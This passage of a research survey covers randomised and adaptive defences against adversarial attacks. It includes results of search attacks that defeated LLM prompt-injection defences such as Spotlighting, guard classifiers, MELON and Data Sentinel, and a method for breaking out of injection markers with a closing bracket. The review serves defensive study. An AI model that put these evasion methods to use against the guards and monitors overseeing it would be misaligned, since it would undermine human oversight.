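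The 1% figure overstates how well Spotlighting worked, even on the static test. It came from a model whose developers had already trained it to resist prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, the standard attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. The next table gives Nasr and colleagues' results for two ordinary models. The search columns show the percentage of tasks for which the search found at least one working attack within 800 queries, not the percentage of attempts that worked.

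| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
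| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The standard attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences to the model and ran only this test could have reported a perfect result that the defence had not caused. Some defences did help against the search attack. Spotlighting reduced its success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to overcome this resistance, but they did not test it.

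Four of the defences in the table are guard classifiers: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor. PIGuard held up best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of 74%. Many successful attacks looked like routine office instructions, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two of them, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against the third, MetaSecAlign, AgentDojo's standard attack reportedly succeeded 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with adversarial training for images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training worked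 better, though it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text as an attack if the model does not repeat the key. The attackers found wording that changed the model's task but still let it repeat the key, so a fresh key for every message would probably not have helped.

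MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the untrusted text must have caused it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked and could write instructions that took effect only in the first run. Keeping MELON secret therefore gave some protection, but under Kerckhoffs's principle a defence should not rely on the secrecy of its method.

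### People and budgets

The human competitors beat every challenge, although nobody told them which model they faced or whether it had a defence. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the humans and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

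Single attempts failed much more often. With MELON, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, down from 11.1% without it. With Spotlighting, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Participants varied in skill and did not put equal effort into each challenge, so the increase doesn't show that Spotlighting made the model weaker.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argued that a defence is not secure if it fails after a day's work on a cluster of processors. Most attackers don't have such a cluster or a specially trained attacking model, but the search attack needed few queries. The median successful attack took between 13 and 46 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

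Access to feedback is probably a bigger difference from real attacks. The search used the agent's responses and, for the guard classifiers, a confidence score. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn what happened when an agent read them, unless they can practise on the same system first. The Cylance attackers got this kind of feedback from a copy of the product, and the Proofpoint attackers got it from returned emails.

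These results don't show that every fixed defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen tasks. Such systems don't need a model to recognise an attack, but they are less useful for tasks in which the agent must read something before deciding what to do.

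### Would a changing defence have held?

Nasr and colleagues kept each defence fixed while they attacked it, so they did not measure whether a defender who responded would have done better. But the same types of attack worked on models with and without the prompting defences, which suggests that some simple changes, such as switching between Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, would probably achieve little.

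Replacing a model after every 1,000 inputs helps against an attacker who waits for a chance mistake, but an attacker who needs about 14 queries will succeed long before the first replacement. Change could still limit how long a successful attack remains useful. Researchers have tested this directly with the Go-playing program KataGo by changing the system and letting attackers try again.

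## When should random choice help, in theory?

A system that changes from time to time is still a fixed target between changes. A defender can avoid this by keeping several models and choosing one at random for each input, so attackers never know which model will handle their next attempt. Whether this helps depends mainly on how many attacks work against more than one of the models.

Theorists often study the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and picks the best reply. The defender is the leader because attackers can study a deployed model and, under Kerckhoffs's principle, should be assumed to have done so. A defender who always uses the same model is playing a pure strategy. In a mixed strategy, the defender sets probabilities, such as 70% for model A and 30% for model B, and makes a fresh random draw for each input. The attacker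 knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

### A coin toss between two filters

Suppose a provider has two spam filters, A and B, and a spammer has two versions of an advert, one that gets past only A and one that gets past only B. If the provider always uses the same filter, the spammer can send the version that gets past it and always succeed. But if the provider secretly tosses a fair coin to choose the filter for each message, either version gets through only half the time.

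A biased coin does worse than a fair one. If the provider uses A with probability p, version 1 succeeds with probability p and version 2 with probability 1 − p. The spammer sends whichever is more likely to succeed, so the success rate is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is lowest when p is ½. With a 70/30 split, the spammer sends version 1 and succeeds 70% of the time.

Now suppose the spammer finds a version 3 that gets past both filters:

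| Spammer sends | Always filter A | Always filter B | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Version 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Version 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The spammer sends version 3 every time, and the coin toss achieves nothing.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the spammer has 100 different adverts. For 40 of them, a single version beats both filters. For the other 60, one version beats A and another beats B, but none beats both. The coin toss stops half of the 60, so 70 adverts get through instead of 100. In general, if a share s of the adverts needs a separate version for each filter, the success rate falls from 1 to 1 − s/2. A random choice between two filters can therefore at most halve the success rate, even when no version of any advert beats both.

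### Models of unequal strength

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a general version of this result. It covers any two classifiers and almost any set of changes that an attacker might make to an input. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can fool each model, and let s be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but never both with the same change. Against an even mix, the attacker's success rate is

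½(η₁ + η₂ − s)

The even mix beats the better model only when s is larger than the gap between η₁ and η₂. Suppose an attacker can fool A on 50% of inputs and B on 60%. If s is 30%, the even mix lowers the attacker's success rate to 40%. If s is 5%, the rate is 52.5%, so the defender should use A alone.

The defender never needs to mix the models in any split other than 50/50. While A is in use more than half the time, the attacker targets A wherever the two models need different attacks, so each equal shift towards B changes the success rate by the same amount. If the first shift helps, the defender should continue to 50/50, where the attacker starts to target B instead. Otherwise, the defender should not mix at all.

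Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, had found a similar all-or-nothing rule. Their attacker watches the defender's decisions, works out which single classifier fits them best, and builds an input to defeat it. Against this targeted attack, the defender should choose between two classifiers with equal probability, however accurate each one is. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

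Two filters that each misjudge 2% of messages can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. The more accurate the filters are, the less they can disagree and the less random choice helps. Vorobeychik and Li also tested spam filters on emails from the energy company Enron, choosing at random between two filters that used different features of a message. This made them harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the filters received more training data and became more alike.

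The 98% figure is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the filters disagree about attacks only as often as they disagree about ordinary messages. A message built to exploit one filter's weights may well fail against the other. The quantity s avoids this assumption because it is measured on the attacks themselves, but this requires a strong attack on both models.

Vorobeychik and Li reached nearly the opposite conclusion for indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker disrupts a broad range of inputs without choosing a particular one. The damage from these attacks hardly depends on which classifier is in use, so the defender should usually rely on the more accurate classifier alone. Vorobeychik and Li placed ordinary spam closer to this kind of attack, and spear phishing, which is aimed at chosen victims, closer to the targeted kind.

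### Adding more models

With more models, the attacker is less likely to guess which one will answer. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if an attacker can fool each of M models on a share η of inputs, no random mix of them can bring the attacker's success rate below η/M. Ten models that can each be fooled on half of all inputs could in principle bring that rate down to 5%, but only if no single change to an input fools two of them.

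Their experiments fell far short of this limit. They tested small, adversarially trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. A single classifier was right on 42.0% of attacked images, and a random choice among five separately trained ones was right on 45.8%. Their own method, which trains each new classifier on attacks against the mix so far, reached 47.4%. Five equally robust classifiers with no attacks in common would have reached about 88%.

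Roy, Chhabra and colleagues (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning*, added a cost for each switch between algorithms. In their worst case, the attacker has an attack for every algorithm that reduces its accuracy to zero. The same attack leaves any other algorithm with a fraction τ of its normal accuracy. If switching is free and the defender chooses evenly among K algorithms with the same normal accuracy a, the accuracy under attack is

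(1 − 1/K) × τ × a

The first factor is the chance that the attacker has prepared for the wrong algorithm. With a = 0.8 and τ = 0.6, accuracy is 0.24 with two algorithms, 0.36 with four and 0.43 with ten, and it cannot exceed 0.48 however many are used. Roy and colleagues found similar diminishing returns in simulations and concluded that a few algorithms may be enough. In their best cases, accuracy was about 0.5 instead of zero. If the penalty for switching is greater than the accuracy it could save, the defender should keep the current algorithm, even though the attacker can defeat it completely.

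### Can a mixture beat every fixed model?

So far, the comparison has been between a mixture and the models in it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, made the broader claim that for any deterministic classifier (one that always gives the same answer to the same input), some mixture does better. Their proof takes any such classifier, finds the best attack on it, and adds a second classifier designed to do as well as possible against that attack. The defender uses the first classifier most of the time and the second occasionally.

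The theorem covers tasks with two labels and an attacker who does not randomise. It also assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for altering inputs, and the defence's score is the error rate minus this penalty. A mixture could therefore score better partly because attacks on it incur a larger penalty, even if it makes no fewer errors.

Pinot and colleagues trained such a mixture on CIFAR-10. It classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 80% instead of 83%. Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested mixtures of this type with an attack designed for them. One mixture's accuracy on attacked images had appeared to be 61.1%, but under this attack it was only 40.7%, below the 45.7% for its first classifier alone.

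The condition on s explains this failure. An attacker could fool the first classifier on about 54% of images and the second on all of them, a gap of about 46 percentage points. The mixture would have helped only if about 84% of the images on which the first classifier could be fooled had required a different attack for each classifier.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomise as well. They proved, under fairly mild technical conditions, that the order of moves then makes no difference to the best result either side can guarantee. The game has an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than a negligible amount by changing alone. A defender who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can therefore announce the best probabilities without weakening the defence, as long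 as each draw stays secret.

Their paper uses points on a line to show the value of mixing. Half of the inputs are negative and sit at 0, while the rest are positive and sit at −1 or +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One rule calls everything left of −½ positive, and the other calls everything right of ½ positive. The attacker can make either rule wrong on every input, but an even mix is wrong only three-quarters of the time. The mix helps with the negative inputs because the attacker has to push each one either left or right, which fools only one of the rules. It doesn't help with the positive inputs, because the attacker can move them all to 0, where both rules call them negative.

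But the defender can do better in this example without flipping a coin, by using a new rule that calls an input positive only if both of the old rules do. No input satisfies both, so the new rule calls everything negative and is wrong half the time instead of three-quarters of the time. Such a rule would be useless in practice, but it shows that a mixture can do better than both of its components and still do worse than a simple combination of them.

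Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that when there are two labels and attacks carry no penalty, every randomised classifier has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well under attack. A randomised spam filter, for example, gives each message some probability of being blocked, and the spammer's best version is the one with the lowest probability. A deterministic filter can instead block every message whose probability is above a fixed cut-off, such as 0.3. The same version is still the spammer's best choice, whatever the cut-off. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who wants the filter to block legitimate mail. The randomised filter's error rate under attack is therefore the average of the error rates for all possible cut-offs, and at least one cut-off must do as well as the average.

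In the spam filter example, the provider could run both filters and block any message that either one flags. Versions 1 and 2 of the advert would then fail every time instead of half the time. This resolves much of the apparent conflict between the theorems, because mixing can beat a limited set of models but adds nothing if that set already includes suitable combinations of them.

A provider may still prefer to choose between the filters at random, because blocking a message when either filter flags it stops more legitimate mail, and running both takes more computing power. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that a random choice among four classifiers was about as robust as averaging the outputs of four, with a quarter of the computation per image. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that if consistency matters more than computation, a defender can make several random draws in advance,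 keep them, and take a majority vote of the resulting predictions, with similar performance under attack. Some of the benefit of a randomised defence may therefore come from combining several predictions, not from being unpredictable.

### Three or more labels

The cut-off argument fails with three labels, because the attacker can push an input towards either of two wrong answers. Suppose there is one input from each of three classes, and the attacker can make any two of them look identical, but not all three. Each pair then has an ambiguous form, to which a deterministic classifier must give a single label. To protect one class, it must give that class's label to both of the ambiguous forms the class can take, so the attacker can cause errors on the other two. Under attack, it is right about at most one class in three. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels for each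 ambiguous form is right half the time.

Most of the theory so far covers two labels. Real systems often have more, so the two-label theorem does not rule out an advantage from random choice in those systems. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) begins to extend the theory to more labels using graph theory.

### Attackers who may decide not to try

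Randomness can also make an attack unprofitable. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, studied people who alter their details to get a favourable decision, such as approval for a loan. Suppose a loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and it costs $60 to satisfy either of two rules or $120 to satisfy both. If the lender uses one known rule, the applicant spends $60 and comes out $40 ahead. If the lender chooses between the rules by coin toss, spending $60 gives the applicant an even chance of the loan, worth $50 on average, and satisfying both rules costs more than the loan is worth, so the applicant does not try.

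The coin toss helps only at intermediate costs. If satisfying both rules cost $40, the applicant would satisfy both, and the toss would make no difference. If satisfying a single rule cost $110, nobody would try to cheat even a fixed rule.

Geary and Gouk found the same pattern with decision trees, which classify people through a series of simple questions. They compared the best single tree with an even mix of two on three datasets, including ones on loan defaults and card fraud. The mix improved accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points at the most favourable costs of cheating, but did not improve it when those costs were very low or very high. Adding more than two trees helped little. The method assumes that the defender knows what cheating costs and that everyone faces the same costs.

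They also tested whether hiding a fixed tree would work as well. On the card-fraud data, a hidden tree at first did at least as well as the openly announced mix. But once people had pooled about 100 of its decisions, they could identify the tree, and it did worse than the mix. People can also learn a mix's probabilities by pooling decisions, but they still can't predict the next draw.

### Attackers and errors outside the theorems

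Learning more can still help an attacker if the models share weaknesses. The targeted attacker in Vorobeychik and Li's main analysis aims at one classifier at a time, but they acknowledge that an attacker who has worked out all the classifiers could look for an input that defeats every one. Such an input would succeed whatever the probability of choosing each classifier. They did not estimate how hard it would be to find.

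These theorems are also about the average success of a single attempt, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explicitly leave repeated attempts out of their analysis. We can learn little from that average about an attacker who can keep trying and needs to get only one malicious email through.

Most of the results count only errors under attack, so they can favour a mix that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If one filter misjudges 2% of ordinary messages and the other 10%, an even mix misjudges 6%, so legitimate users face three times as many errors as they would with the better filter alone. The extra errors also help attackers who wait for a chance mistake.

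## Does randomness hold up against attackers who expect it?

The theorems on mixtures assume the attacker already has the best attack, but a real attacker has to find it, and randomness can make the search harder. An attacker with white-box access to an image classifier usually follows the gradient in small steps and recomputes it after each one. If the defence adds fresh noise or a random transformation before each classification, each gradient comes from a slightly different model. A step that helps under one draw may do nothing under the next, and the finished image will be classified under a new draw that the attacker has never seen.

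In 2018 Xie and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind for photographs. It randomly rescales each image and places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allows about 12,500 arrangements. When they attacked it with images built to work across a small, fixed set of arrangements, the classifier still recognised 32.8% of the photographs it had originally got right. They considered an attack on a much larger set computationally impossible.

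### Averaging over the draws

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that such an attack was practical. The attacker doesn't need to know which draw the defence will make, only how it makes them. At each step they run their own copy of the defence several times, compute a gradient each time, and move in the average direction. If t is the random transformation and f is the model's output, this works because

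∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) × (∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₖ(x)))

where E is the average over all possible draws and t₁ to tₖ are the k draws that the attacker makes. The method, called expectation over transformation, finds an input that fools the model under most draws. A spammer could do something similar to the filter that ignores a random third of the words, by adding so much padding that any two-thirds of it is enough.

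Averaging reduced the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' defence from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the model ten times out of ten. They also attacked a defence that randomly switches off parts of the neural network. Its developers had tested it with a single step along a single gradient. When Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at every step, its accuracy fell to zero, or to below 10% under the stricter ten-out-of-ten rule.

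### More noise, less accuracy

Attackers often don't need to average over several random draws at each step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier attacks on five randomised defences using one draw per step. The attacks still succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time, provided the steps were small or numerous enough. Each step used a new draw, so the randomness averaged out over the course of the attack. The attack on Xie and colleagues' defence succeeded with 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack.

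The obvious response is to add more noise, but noise also confuses the model. Designers therefore train the model on noisy inputs until it learns to ignore the noise, and the attacker's gradients then hardly depend on the draw. Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off in a simple case. Each input is a number. One class clusters around −1 and the other around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the model chooses a class by the number's sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move any input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

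| Version | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random number added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Same, with the model retrained | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

With the random number, the model is right less often under attack than it was with no defence. The robustness measure in the last column, which researchers often use, still improves, but only because the model now gets many inputs wrong before anyone attacks them. Retraining and voting restore the accuracy and remove the apparent gain.

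The same thing happened with real images. Gao and colleagues tested up to six random transformations applied in sequence. Training the model on transformed images brought its ordinary accuracy back above 90%, and attacks then succeeded nearly every time. Heavy random noise did slow attackers. With 1,000 gradient computations, attacks aiming for a specific wrong answer succeeded 40.3% of the time with averaging and 34.8% without it. In a summary for a wider audience, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), they wrote that they could find no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers.

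Another suggestion is to use randomness to choose between parts of a task that each need a separate attack. This requires parts that really are separate. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) examined a spam filter made of 100 decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Nine of the 57 available features appeared in at least 80 of the trees, so choosing trees at random would do little to stop a spammer who altered those nine.

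### When one success is enough

Randomness can also make a defence worse. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, considered an attacker who sends the same input again and again and needs it to work once. They call the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomised model classifies the input correctly with probability p, and each draw is independent, the chance that it is right on all N tries is

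p^N

With p = 0.95 and N = 20, this is about 0.36, so a filter that blocks a malicious email 95% of the time has about a 64% chance of letting it through at least once in 20 tries.

If the filter made its random draw once and kept it, resending an identical email would achieve nothing. This makes the fixed version safer on average over many inputs, but not for each one. Take 100 emails, all with p = 0.95. With the draw fixed, the filter blocks about 95 and delivers the other five on every try. With fresh draws, about 64 get through at least once in 20 tries. But the sender of one of those five emails would do better against the fixed filter. Lucas and colleagues state their inequality for every input, although their argument supports it only as an average.

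They measured the effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes. As the number of tries grew, the randomised version's accuracy fell below that of a version with fixed noise, even with 100 copies in each vote. These were ordinary test images, so repetition alone caused the fall. The comparison is somewhat biased against randomness because the attacker may only resend identical copies. An attacker who can alter the input between tries gets new chances against a fixed model too.

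The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the setting. A login system can lock an account after about ten failures, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that spammers and phishers can often retry without limit.

### When the same input must keep working

This may seem to contradict Goodfellow's argument that a model should keep changing. But Goodfellow's attacker finds one mistake and then repeats it thousands of times, whereas Lucas and colleagues' attacker stops after one success. Suppose again that the filter blocks every email with probability 0.95:

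| Attacker's aim | Fixed draw | Fresh draw for each email |
|---|---|---|
| Get one particular email through within 20 tries | 5% chance | 64% chance |
| Get as many of 10,000 emails through as possible | About 9,980 delivered | About 500 delivered |

In the second row, the spammer facing a fixed draw needs about 20 tries to find an email that gets through, and then copies it. Fresh draws prevent this because no email gets through reliably. They also help when an attacker needs several successes in a row. If an intruder's patterned glasses fool a randomised door camera 60% of the time, the chance of getting in on ten consecutive mornings is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

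An attacker can remove this advantage by finding an input that works under nearly every random draw, and averaging over draws is one way to find it. The images that fooled Xie and colleagues' defence ten times out of ten would have been about as useful against a fixed model.

How often the provider makes a new draw also matters. If it draws once a week, someone resending the same email needs 20 weeks to get 20 independent tries, but an email that works on Monday will keep working until the next draw. A provider worried about a single break-in should therefore prefer infrequent draws, while one worried about mass mailings should prefer frequent ones.

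Making a new random draw for every email doesn't make the defence agile, because the draws all come from the same distribution. An attacker who averages over many draws is attacking that distribution, which doesn't change. Gao and colleagues make an exception for defences whose range of possible transformations changes over time. Retraining or replacing the model would also change the target.

### How much did randomness contribute?

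Lucas and colleagues also tested whether defences need their randomness. They took three randomised defences, made a version of each with fixed noise, and attacked both the fixed and random versions. With randomised smoothing, the two versions performed about equally once each vote used five or more noisy copies. The two versions performed nearly identically throughout for a defence that cleans up images using an energy-based model (a model that scores how natural an image looks).

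The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually turning noise into an image. Removing the noise is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. The original version kept 88% accuracy under attack. Accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two patterns used in turn, while three patterns did as well as the original. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness came from the cleaning process.

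Later tests point the other way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found that defences of this type lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew every random draw in advance. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, give these accuracies for one such defence on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
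|---|---|
| Draw unknown, no averaging | 71.9% |
| Draw unknown, with averaging | 59.3% |
| Draw fixed and known | 23.7% |

The most likely reason for the gap between 67% and 23.7% is that Lucas and colleagues used a weak attack. They relied on DiffPure's published code, and computing exact gradients through a diffusion model takes so much memory that early tests used approximations. DiffPure's developers had reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to Liu and Wei, two later teams using stronger attacks measured about 46%.

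This dispute supports the other claim in Lucas and colleagues' title, that randomness hinders evaluators. Noise makes it hard to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the gradients were poor. Evaluators often check this with black-box attacks, but noise weakens those too. Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a randomised defence also test a version with the randomness fixed.

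An evaluator can run a simple check on a fixed version of a defence by trying every point on a grid in a small slice of the space around an image. Lucas and colleagues tried this on a defence that was already deterministic. The grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of a gradient attack found only 63%. On an undefended model, the figures were 98% and 92%. The defence had mainly made the model's mistakes harder to find by following gradients.

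It is debatable which of Liu and Wei's figures describes DiffPure's security. Real attackers usually won't know the random draw, so 23.7% is probably too pessimistic for a single try. But 59.3% isn't guaranteed either, because the averaged attack only weakly resembled the best attack on any particular draw (a correlation of about 0.17). *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should target the model's average output, taken over enough draws to make that average effectively deterministic.

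Randomness protects even less when attackers can retry. When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and counted a defence as beaten if any of several draws failed, accuracy fell below 17.19%. A majority vote over many cleaned copies gave partial protection, but accuracy fell to about zero when they switched to an attack that spreads smooth changes over many neighbouring pixels.

### Noisy answers to black-box attackers

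Randomness is more useful against an attacker who can only send queries. Without gradients, such an attacker compares the scores of two nearly identical inputs to see which change helped. If the noise in each score is ten times as large as the difference between them, a single comparison is almost useless. Averaging reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of repeats, so cutting it to half the size of the difference takes 400 repeats of each input. An attack that needed 1,000 queries might then need hundreds of thousands, enough for a rate limit or a stateful defence to stop it.

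The defender can add noise to the input before classification or to the scores the model reports. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) explains that changing the input may cause mistakes on ordinary inputs, while changing only the scores leaves the model's decision intact. Adding noise to the scores therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, but it can't mislead an attacker who looks only at the decision.

Patient attackers can still average out the noise, as Lowd and Meek pointed out for spam filters. Gao and colleagues add that a black-box attacker may be able to work out which transformations the defence uses and then average over them on their own computer, without sending more queries.

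### Secrets renewed for each request

Some defences use randomness to hide information that the attacker needs. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with a method called polymorphic prompt assembling. Many applications put markers such as brackets around untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can write a closing bracket followed by an instruction, which then appears to come from outside the markers. For each request, the method picks a random pair of markers from a list of 84.

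If the list has n pairs, an attacker who knows the list guesses the right one with probability 1/n. Wrong guesses also succeed sometimes, with an average probability q, so the overall chance of success is

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × q

With 100 pairs and q = 5%, this is 5.95%. A longer list helps little, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from attacks that work without the right markers. A short list is also vulnerable to retries. Someone who keeps guessing one pair from a list of 84 has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 84 requests.

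Wang and colleagues tried 1,200 known attacks five times each on four models. The attacks succeeded just under 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4% on DeepSeek-V3 and about 8% on Llama 3. In a separate test of the same attacks on GPT-3.5, they compared five ways of describing the markers in the prompt. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best description and 95% with the worst. Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

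A revised version in Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, creates a new pair of markers for every request from the time, a session identifier and a random number. Guessing is then hopeless however often the attacker tries. If the model reveals a pair in its answer, the pair is useless for the next request, whereas a pair from the old list would come up again. These are the success rates of three attacks:

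| Attack | Model | Markers from the list | Fresh markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling and urgency | Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 38% |
| Disguised spelling and urgency | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |
| Claims meant to override the model's instructions | Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0% |
| Instruction split into pieces | Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 13% |

The fall from 88% to 38% is too large to be chance, but the fall on DeepSeek could be. It is also unclear whether freshness caused the improvement. The disguised-spelling attack used the same text every time, and the model never revealed a marker in those runs, so secrecy can hardly explain why the attack failed more often. The new markers' format may be the reason, since Wang and colleagues had found that some formats work much better than others. Testing a single fixed pair of the new-style markers would separate the two explanations.

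Dorzhiev and Liu used fixed templates throughout, so the attackers in this study did not adapt either. An adaptive attacker might ignore the markers and keep rewriting the text until the model obeyed it from inside them, as Nasr and colleagues' search attack did with Spotlighting. Renewing the markers gives no obvious protection against that.

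## Does switching among several models stop attacks from carrying over?

In a moving target defence, the provider switches between models or replaces them, hoping that an attack built on one will fail on the next. Colbaugh and Glass (2013) proposed an early version in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries*, switching at random between two equally good classifiers to make the system harder to reverse-engineer. Their method outperformed standard static methods in two cyber defence applications.

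### A different model for each customer

In *Defeating Machine Learning*, Klein and Peters (2015), who worked at the security company BluVector, described an attacker who has a copy of a malware detector. The attacker re-encodes a malicious program until it gets past the copy, and can then use it against every customer. Klein and Peters proposed retraining the detector on each customer's own files, so that the attacker's copy would differ from the detector each customer runs.

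They thought that giving each customer a random selection of the vendor's training files would not be enough, since this adds no new data. Retraining the detector on files it has labelled itself would only reinforce its existing judgements. They preferred to retrain it on files it had misclassified locally, after an analyst had corrected the labels.

To test this, they trained ten new detectors on the vendor's 40,000 training files plus 1,000 harmless local files that the original detector had wrongly flagged. The new detectors wrongly flagged an average of 6.7% of such files, and did about as well as the original on the vendor's own test files. Any two of them shared about 46% of their errors. If this means 46% of all the errors either one made, as the diagrams suggest, then one detector also made about 63% of the other's errors.

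A malicious file that beat one customer's detector might therefore still beat about half of the others. These were also ordinary errors, whereas an attacker could look for files that fool as many detectors as possible. In a live demonstration, Klein and Peters tested four of the new detectors on malware that had beaten the original. They concluded that the variety protected customers, but their slides gave no success rate.

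In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) proposed that devices make their own models. Their main example was a car that reads road signs. An attacker can buy one, extract the factory model and use it to design stickers that fool every car of that type. In their design, each car makes 20 new models, each by adding random noise to the factory model's parameters and retraining the result on stored images. The 20 models then vote on each sign. Making them took about 45 minutes on a small onboard computer. The random numbers act as the key in Kerckhoffs's sense.

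The team built altered images that always fooled the factory model and tried them on a new model of the same design. About 7% also fooled the new model for road signs and handwritten digits, and 17% did for CIFAR-10. With enough noise, voting stopped 98% of attacks on road signs and CIFAR-10. Training the new models from scratch worked better but took up to four times as long.

These low transfer rates depend partly on the attack, which made the smallest change that would fool the factory model. When Song and colleagues allowed larger changes, more attacks transferred. They also built every attack on the factory model alone. An attacker with the training images could make 20 models by the same method and look for a sticker that fools most of them.

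### How Morphence makes and replaces its models

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) describes a system that replaces its whole pool of models at intervals. The system starts with one accurate base model. To make each new model, or "student", it adds random noise to the base model's parameters, which moves the decision boundary but reduces accuracy. It then retrains the student on its own version of the training images, such as rotated or shifted copies. If the accuracy does not recover, it tries again with less noise. It then applies adversarial training to some of the students.

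In the main tests, each pool had ten student models. Five received adversarial training in the handwritten-digit tests, and eight or nine did in the CIFAR-10 tests.

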